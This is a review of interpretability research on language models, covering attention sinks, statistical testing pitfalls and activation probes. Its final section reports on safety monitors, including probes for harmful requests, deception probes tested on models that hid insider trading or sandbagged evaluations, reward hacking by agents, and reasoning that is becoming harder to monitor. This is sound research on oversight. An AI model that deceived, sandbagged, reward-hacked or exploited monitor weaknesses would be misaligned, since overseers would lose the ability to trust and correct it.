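In most language models, one token, called an attention sink, gets far more attention than its meaning would justify. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks and reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. BERT has sinks at the markers that separate sentences, and vision models have them at background patches.

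Definitions of a sink vary. One rule cited in the survey requires a sink to receive more than 1,000 times the average total attention. Since the weights each token gives out add up to 1, the average total received is also 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore cannot contain a sink under this rule. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) treat a sink as forming at the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3.

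One common explanation starts from the softmax, which distributes a total weight of 1 even when no token is relevant. If ten tokens each score 0, each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant value vectors. If the first token's score rises to 5, its weight becomes 0.94 and the other nine share the remaining 0.06. Because the first token's value vector is usually short, the head then adds almost nothing.

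Massive activations help create sinks but probably aren't the only cause. Yang and Song found that in Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, while massive activations appeared abruptly at layer 6 in both groups. They also found that the distribution of variance over directions changed two to three layers before a sink formed. Compared with random edits of the same size, editing this distribution weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

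Researchers disagree about what attention sinks do. Some think they absorb surplus attention, which lets a head switch off. Others think they act as a constant bias or slow the mixing of information between tokens. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' value vectors averaged about 0.2 with one another. When a head gives small weights to many tokens, the direction their value vectors share can build up in the output, and the sink cancels part of it. Shrinking the first token's value vectors to zero made the model's predictions steadily worse.

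That experiment counts against the idea that sinks add nothing, but it is also what we would expect if sinks act as a bias. In a model that starts every text with the same marker, nothing later in the text can affect the marker's vector, so its value vectors are the same for every text. A constant vector is still a bias even if it opposes the others. The finding by Sun and colleagues that massive activations can be replaced by their averages with little harm also supports the bias account.

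Sinks can badly distort the usual summaries. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and divides the rest equally among ten others. Its entropy is 0.56, the same as spreading attention evenly over fewer than two tokens. Excluding the first token and rescaling the other weights gives an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3, which corresponds to ten tokens. Sinks can also inflate the average attention distance. If token 500 gives half its attention to the first token, the average distance is about 250 even when the rest goes to nearby tokens.

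Dangal and Shakya had this problem in their averages. Mean weights fell with distance and then levelled off, but at exactly 100 tokens the mean weight in LLaMA-3.2-1B jumped to 3.7 times its value at five tokens. Their sample at that distance included pairs in which the earlier token was the sink, so they excluded it. Another remedy is to report the sink's share separately and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1.

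### Similar attention, different causes

Outside researchers can't record attention in closed models such as GPT-4o, so they often study open models and hope that the findings apply to closed ones too. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well one model stands in for another. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. For each deletion, they recorded the sentence's causal attribution, which is the change in the log-odds of the answer. They compared models using r², the share of variance in one set of values that a linear fit to the other explains. The table gives median r² values for pairs among five open models.

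| Comparison between two models | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.650 |
| Causal attributions | 0.399 |
| Mean attention | 0.904 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 |
| One model's mean attention and the other's attributions | 0.005 |

The models had very similar attention patterns but often differed in which sentences affected their answers. Rollout, one way of summarizing attention, agreed well between models, but its r² with mean or maximum attention was at most 0.054. A researcher could therefore reach very different conclusions about which sentences matter by using rollout instead of mean or maximum attention.

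The 0.005 figure may understate how informative attention is. In the paper's formula, an attribution is positive or negative depending on which answer the sentence supports, while attention is never negative. Attention could therefore closely follow the size of the effects and still have a low r² with the signed values. The high agreement in attention may partly reflect factors that affect every model alike, such as sentence length.

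Deleting sentences was more useful for understanding a closed model, GPT-4o. For the third of prompts in which one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B was 82% accurate at identifying the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o, compared with 63% for a simple measure of word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's accuracy was only 47%.

### Attention to false claims

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even when X is false, but the models often said no because they checked whether X was true. For 500 false claims, the researchers measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that fell on the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, this share was higher when the model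 answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 2.2% for wrong answers and 1.6% for right ones.

Longer claims have more tokens to receive attention, so length could produce such a difference if models also get longer claims wrong more often. Nguyen and Salim therefore fitted a regression that predicted the attention share from the claim's length and whether the answer was wrong. Controlling for length reduced the difference in Qwen 3.5 27B from 2.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but the difference remained significant in the same nine models.

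The analysis also needs to control for the sink. Suppose the first token gets 90% of the attention on correctly answered questions and 80% on the others, and the claim always gets a fifth of the rest. The claim's share then doubles from 2% to 4%, although its share relative to the other non-sink tokens is unchanged. Excluding the first token and rescaling the remaining weights would rule this out. Claims also differ in how familiar or obviously false they are, which could affect both attention and answers. To control for this, a researcher could hold the claim fixed and compare wordings that a model answers correctly with ones it gets wrong. Averaging over every head avoids the need to correct for multiple comparisons, which arises when researchers search hundreds of heads for the strongest correlation.

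Even with these controls, the correlation wouldn't show that attention causes the errors. Nguyen and Salim tested this by lowering the attention scores from answer tokens to the claim before the softmax. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on belief questions about true and false claims combined rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. Its accuracy at judging whether claims were true fell by only about one point, so the model had not just become more inclined to say yes. But eight of the other models changed by about one point or less, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse. In most of the models, extra attention to the claim may therefore accompany fact-checking without being its main cause. Telling the models not to check facts worked much better, raising average accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar expressions.

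## Separating findings from chance and from artefacts

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested 8,064 small volumes of the scan, called voxels, for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed when there is no real effect, so about eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. Smoothing the scans had also made neighbouring voxels vary together, which tends to produce false positives in clusters. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels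 passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a neural network. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights and averaged the token vectors of each sentence. Several principal components correlated with the sentiment of the sentences, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out data, although the network had never been trained.

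The salmon's active voxels were noise. Some of the correlations in the random BERT may be noise too, but noise doesn't easily explain a probe that works on held-out sentences. More likely, the probe works because a random network still gives different words different vectors. The average of those vectors reflects which words a sentence contains, and words like "boring" and "wonderful" indicate sentiment. The probe then uses real information that did not come from training the network. New data would expose a chance finding, but this artefact would reappear in every new sample, so researchers need other tests to detect it.

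### Correcting for a search

Suppose a researcher computes the correlation between sentiment and each of the first 50 principal components at each of 12 layers. That makes 600 tests, and at the 5% level about 30 will be significant on average even if no component is related to sentiment. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a component that correlates with sentiment by chance at one layer will often do so at the next, which can make a false finding look consistent across layers.

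The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the chance of even one false finding is at most 600 × 0.05/600 = 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent. However, such a strict threshold misses many weak but real effects.

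In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) instead proposed limiting the expected share of findings that are false. Their procedure for m tests and a chosen rate q has three steps.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most q × i/m.
3. Accept the findings with the i smallest p-values.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so only the first three pass. Under their procedure with q = 0.05, the fourth p-value, for a reduction in deaths, also passes because its threshold is 0.0133. The fifth exceeds its threshold of 0.0167, and all the later ones exceed theirs. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the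 procedure controls the false discovery rate for independent tests, and later work extended the result to some kinds of dependence.

Their method suits a first screening of hundreds of attention heads or thousands of sparse autoencoder features, where a few false leads do little harm. Bonferroni is safer when a paper's conclusion depends on a single finding. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) also controls the false discovery rate, using knockoffs. These are artificial copies of the features that add no information about the label beyond what the real features provide. A feature counts as a finding only if it clearly outperforms its copy. The paper suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of its 129 findings are false. This is slightly too strong, because the method limits the average share of false findings over repeated analyses, and a particular list can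 contain more.

Either correction works only if the researcher counts every test, including those on layers, token positions and prompts left out of the paper. Repeated checks on a deployed model also count as tests.

### Comparing with random networks

Correcting for 600 tests would not remove the artefact in the random BERT, because the relation between its activations and sentiment is probably real. With more sentences, the p-values would get even smaller. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a test that replaces guessing with random networks as the standard of comparison. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on B random versions of it, and calculates

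p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With B = 20 random networks, a trained network that beats them all has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If three of them match or beat it, the p-value is 4/21, or 0.19.

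In the original version of the paper, Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 20 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on random networks. Their advantage did grow in the later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT significantly beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common label.
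- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M on their names. The random versions kept the trained embedding table, which already contained some information about location. The last layers of the trained model were still significantly better.

Averaged random vectors preserve much of the information about which words occur, and that information is a strong basis for predicting sentiment, so the first result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The test also has little power with 20 random networks, since a single one that matches the trained network raises p to 2/21, or 0.095.

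Twenty random networks are also too few when a researcher tests many layers. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0042, and p can't get that low with fewer than 239 random networks. The researcher can instead compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network, which needs fewer random networks. The trained and random networks then benefit equally from the search for the best layer, and there is only one test.

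Random weights are one example of a null model. Méloux and colleagues list several others, which suit different claims.

| Null model | What it means if the real result is clearly stronger |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Training contributed to the result |
| Random blocks with the trained embedding table | The trained blocks add something to the embeddings |
| New random weights in one block | The result depends on what that block learned |
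| Random rotation of the activations at one layer | The result depends on particular coordinates, or on how later layers read them |
| Shuffled labels | The activations are related to the labels |
| A partly trained version of the model | Later training contributed to the result |

The sentiment probe on the random BERT would probably pass a test against shuffled labels, so passing that test can't support a claim about training. A random rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way restores its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the sparse autoencoders that Heap and colleagues trained on random transformers also serve as null models.

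### Choosing the layer on the test data

A researcher who scores a probe at 12 layers on the test data and reports the best score will usually overstate the probe's accuracy, because choosing the highest score favours layers that did well by chance. Suppose the probe is no better than guessing at any layer, and there are 100 test examples, half from each class. Each accuracy then has a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of the 12 accuracies would be about 58% on average. With 10,000 examples, it would be less than 51%. In practice, the layers are scored on the same test examples, so their errors overlap and the bias is smaller.

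Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this problem. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues explain that correction limits the number of false findings, whereas selecting results by their strength inflates the apparent size even of real effects. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on separate validation data. When data are scarce, they can use nested cross-validation, in which an inner round chooses the layer and an outer round scores that choice on examples the inner round never used.

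*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this method for probes that predict whether a model will solve a programming task. Over 50 random splits of 444 tasks, the inner round chose layer 30 most often, but in only 16 splits, followed by layer 29 in 13. So a claim that a model represents something "at layer 30" can be much less certain than the probe's accuracy.

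The bias from choosing a layer on test data varies in size. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied six models of electrical brain recordings (EEG). Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best AUROC or accuracy by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether an inner layer appeared to beat the output layer. In language models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found an average bias of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Small test sets probably explain some of the difference, since one of the EEG benchmarks had only 159 test recordings, from four people.

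*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias in two language models. But it compares nested cross-validation with a fixed setting, and this comparison doesn't measure how much a researcher would gain by choosing the best setting on the test data.

### Related prompts and single training runs

Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of a score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains how they draw n examples at random from the n in the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this perhaps 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the scores. This method assumes that the examples are independent, but many studies use hundreds of prompts that are not, because they were made by inserting different names or facts into a few templates.

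Suppose a test set has 20 templates with 10 prompts each, and a probe is right on every prompt from 16 templates and wrong on every prompt from the other four, so its accuracy is 80%. An ordinary bootstrap treats the 200 prompts as independent and gives an interval of about 74.5% to 85.5%. A clustered bootstrap resamples whole templates. A typical draw might contain 14 or 18 successful templates out of 20, so the interval is wider, from 60% to 95%.

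Real prompts from one template seldom agree so completely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard formula for the general case,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. In the example, ρ is 1 and the 200 prompts are worth only 20. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 36.

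Correcting for clustering can have a small or very large effect. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, in groups of six that shared the same background literature. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11–27% and left the ranking of the models unchanged. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), accounting for clustering made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold, making the intervals less than a tenth of their proper width.

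With or without clustering, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width if a probe is right on all 50 test examples, because every resample scores 100%. For small samples with scores near 0% or 100%, Anglin recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 93% to 100% in this example. For clustered data, Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples clusters and then examples within them. It was more accurate than the clustered bootstrap when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but gave intervals that were too wide when each had written only a few.

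Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used this kind of resampling to study how Pythia models learn the task Makelov and colleagues used with GPT-2. In this task, a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, and the right next word is "Mary". Early in training, the models score the wrong name, John, above the right one. Replacing the outputs of certain attention heads with averages raised the score of the right name relative to the wrong one in all four models tested, and every interval was above zero. A stricter measure also required the right name to gain on a third name that wasn't in the sentence. This measure improved in all four models too, but its interval was above zero in only two.

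An interval computed over prompts describes a single trained network, and adding prompts can't show whether another training run would give the same result. Dahiya and Blondin therefore examined nine more runs of the 160M model, with a different random seed, data order or set of initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance early in training in all nine.

Other effects are less robust. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned their six models on five datasets and compared each with a version that started from random weights. In only 5 of the 30 cases was the average benefit of pretraining more than twice its standard deviation across five seeds. Even if the pretrained model did better with all five seeds, a two-sided sign test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The seed determined which people were in the test set for some datasets, but only the randomness of training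 for others, so the standard deviations are not directly comparable between datasets.

### Explanations that fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues sort the failures of interpretability research into four kinds:

- **Estimation error:** the result is imprecise because there are too few inputs, interventions or training runs.
- **Misspecification:** none of the explanations under consideration fits well, for instance when a researcher uses only linear probes for a property that the model represents nonlinearly.
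- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between result and claim:** the analysis measures one thing and the conclusion is about another, as when a researcher takes a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses the property.

More data of the same kind reduces only estimation error. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the root of many of the field's problems. In their framework, a researcher must specify a set of candidate explanations, a set of questions about the network and a measure of error. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest average error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

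One of their examples is a network with two parallel pathways, each sufficient on its own. In a minimal version, the input x is 0 or 1, two units a and b both copy x, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing a unit sets it to 0. The table shows the output for x = 1 and the predictions from three explanations.

| Removed | Actual output | "Only a produces the output" | "Only b produces the output" | "Either is enough" |
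|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers often test a proposed circuit, a small part of the network thought to produce a behaviour, by removing everything outside it. Testing the first explanation this way means removing b, and testing the second means removing a. Both pass their own test perfectly, even though they contradict each other. Testing every explanation on every row of the table leaves only the third. Running the same tests on a million inputs wouldn't help, and neither would choosing the simpler explanation, because the first two are equally simple.

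This kind of redundancy also occurs in real language models. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed components that seemed important and found that other parts of the network compensated. Researchers who exhaustively searched small networks found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when the weights were random.

### Objections to stricter testing

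Some researchers think better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as restricted probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. That is fair, but the two-pathway example supports the first view, because a better set of interventions resolved it, which no p-value or confidence interval could have done.

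Others hold that a network has one true mechanism, which researchers have to find. The example is compatible with this view, since the two units do work in one particular way and a complete set of interventions reveals it. But large networks have too many possible interventions to test them all. BERT's 144 attention heads alone can be removed in about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. A researcher who believes in a single mechanism therefore still has to show that the interventions tested rule out the alternatives.

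A third view is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues answer that a test of usefulness without a null model or an estimate of uncertainty can also produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons". The need for an estimate of uncertainty is hard to dispute, but the right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to sort film reviews doesn't need to know whether a probe works because of BERT's training or because random vectors preserve the words. For them, the relevant baseline is the simplest method that sorts the reviews well enough. In the EEG study, none of the six models recognised emotions or imagined movements better than a simple measure of signal strength in five frequency bands.

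Méloux and colleagues accept that exploratory work doesn't need these tests, because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. The problem arises when a researcher uses the same data to find a pattern and to confirm it. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this by selecting attention heads on one set of prompts, fixing the selection, and measuring its effect on prompts with different names and templates. The tests also often take little computation, since shuffling labels or resampling prompts requires no retraining and can reuse activations already recorded.

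## Predicting behaviour from internal signals

Companies that run language models would like to use activations to detect three things: a property of the input, such as whether a user wants help with a crime; the model's next action, such as whether it is about to make a mistake or cheat; and information that the model represents but doesn't express. A monitor for any of these has to beat guessing and compete with the simpler method of reading the text.

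How well text can replace internal signals depends on what is being predicted. A good enough reader can usually tell from a request's text alone whether it is harmful. What a model does next also depends on its weights, so a reader who doesn't know that model may predict it badly. Content that a model represents internally but doesn't express may leave no trace in the text.

### Harmful requests to Gemini

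*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful requests look a lot like legitimate ones, such as a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Having a second language model read every request might double the cost of the service, while a probe adds almost nothing because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

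The main difficulty was that Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the activations for many texts of that length don't fit into the memory of the training hardware. Training an attention probe on long texts worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for probes that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones. Their long test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code, with a harmful or harmless request inserted into it.

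A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and all other tokens score −1. The request alone averages 4. Inside a text of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997, compared with −1 for the same text without the request. No practical threshold can separate those two averages. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but its weights still add up to 1, so hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can together outweigh the few that matter.

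Taking the maximum solves this, because the highest score is 4 however long the text is. The MultiMax probe takes the maximum along each of several learned directions and adds these maxima. But longer texts are then more likely to cause false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless message of 100 tokens causes a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and then the maximum over windows, so a single odd token has less influence.

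| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless texts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
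| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last column combines nine kinds of test data and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In Kramár and colleagues' results table, both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have lower errors than every probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The margins are small and the error bars wide, so it is safer to conclude that a good probe comes close to a language model that reads the text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In their review of earlier work, Bajwa and Poesio similarly report that probes for high-stakes conversations rival fine-tuned language models with up to a million times less computation.

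Other changes in the data remained hard. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of a conversation, while Flash missed 14%. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. But on a set of known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. The techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

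The probe and the language model fail on different requests, so combining them can help. In a cascade, the probe's score is used alone when it is very low or very high, and the remaining requests go to Flash. With 8% of requests going to Flash, the error was lower than for either method alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the best setting was chosen by its error on the test data, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

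They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. It found designs resembling MultiMax without having been given one. The findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs in Gemini.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are therefore real.

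Even if a monitor caught all 100 harmful requests, 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are.

On short prompts, the Gemini probe caught 91.4% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary traffic. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, about 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

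A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If a language model with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate examined the 10,089 alarms in the example, it would keep 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% would be real. But the harmless requests that set off a probe are probably the ones that resemble attacks, so the second check may wrongly flag them too. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the short, harmless security questions in the tests. At that rate, about 1,400 false alarms would remain, and about 5% of the alarms would be real. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to another automatic check, but not if it leads straight to a ban.

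### What the model will do

A system that predicts when a model is about to make a mistake could send the question to a stronger model or a person. The probes for programming tasks discussed earlier predicted success before the model had written any code. According to *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Afzal and colleagues found that, before a model completes a chain of reasoning, its activations already contain information about whether the chain will succeed.

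Comparing such results with predictions from the text alone is essential, because a question's wording often indicates how hard it is. For example, a model might get 95% of arithmetic questions right and 40% of questions about tax law. On a test with equal numbers of both, a predictor that recognises only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.81. A probe with the same score may have learned to detect only the topic. Researchers can check this by training a text classifier on the same questions and labels, or by scoring the probe separately within each topic.

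Deception differs from other actions because the model's own words are meant to mislead. Bajwa and Poesio describe probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built in 2025 to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. The Apollo team trained the probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, a design that Bajwa and Poesio later reused. They tested the probes on responses in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Logistic regression was the best method for telling deceptive responses from unrelated conversations, but the methods performed about equally well at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

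These two comparisons measure different abilities. A probe that only recognised talk of share dealing would easily separate the insider-trading responses from unrelated conversations, but not the lies from honest answers in the same scenario. A company that monitors all its traffic needs a probe with both abilities. It also faces the base-rate problem, because most conversations involve no deception.

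Reading the text would probably work better on the insider-trading test than on the sandbagging test. A reader who sees the whole insider-trading transcript can compare the trade with what the model later says about it. In sandbagging, a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake unless the model writes down its reason, so activations could add more information. It is less certain that they would do so reliably, because Bajwa and Poesio's own deception probes performed poorly on the Roleplaying data.

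The newest evidence on actions concerns reward hacking, in which a model scores highly on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs for three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents. These rates depend on a broad definition. The behaviours Goodfire describes include copying a remembered solution against instructions, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that the task is an evaluation.

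Goodfire's researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference in mean activations between simple, artificial code examples. To check what it represents, they looked for the internet texts that lie furthest along it. One text described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. This is decent evidence that the direction represents cheating in general rather than a quirk of the code examples. But because both texts describe cheating, an honest model that discusses how someone might cheat could activate the direction too. The claim in the researchers' title that models "know" they are cheating therefore needs further support.

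According to Goodfire, probes for this signal catch cases that language models miss when reading the written reasoning, and the probes generalise well beyond their training data. This direct comparison with text is the kind of evidence these monitors need, but Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. The comparison is also fair only if both monitors have the same false-alarm rate.

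False alarms are a smaller problem here than for Gemini because reward hacking is so common. If half of all runs involve it, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 1% of the rest, 98.9% of its alarms are correct. But a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time. The monitor may be more useful for locating the hacks. Goodfire suggests pausing runs during a hack and repairing the broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating.

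### What the model doesn't say

Many safety monitors rely on the reasoning that models write before they answer, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of the institute's tests measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes.

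OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction after pretraining and to some changes in architecture. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their reasoning shows. This ability and this control are both imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. If so, activations may become the best remaining source of information about some of what a model has worked out.

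Boppana and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, tested how early a model's final answer is available. They used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

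- An attention probe read the activations up to that point.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer at once, which they call forced answering.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and reported the answer it pointed to, if any.

Linear probes on single tokens were close to chance. On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, while the text monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and by only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

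In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, but not all of the model's reasoning is. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, not Python 2. Across MMLU-Redux, the model reconsidered or otherwise changed course less than half as often in responses where the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

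A decodable answer might still change later, so the researchers also tested stopping the reasoning early. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence, and using the probe's answer, kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold kept 97% of the accuracy with half the tokens. Much of the later reasoning therefore made no difference to the answer.

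The comparison with the text monitor overstates what activations add. The instructions discouraged Gemini from solving the question itself, because the aim was to measure what the reasoning had revealed. A capable model that answered an easy question itself would usually pick the same option as DeepSeek-R1, since both would usually be right. Forced answering also worked about as well as the probe in the large models, without needing access to activations. The probe's advantage is that it can run continuously with little computation. A stronger test would use only questions that the probed model gets wrong, where knowing the right answer doesn't help predict its answer.

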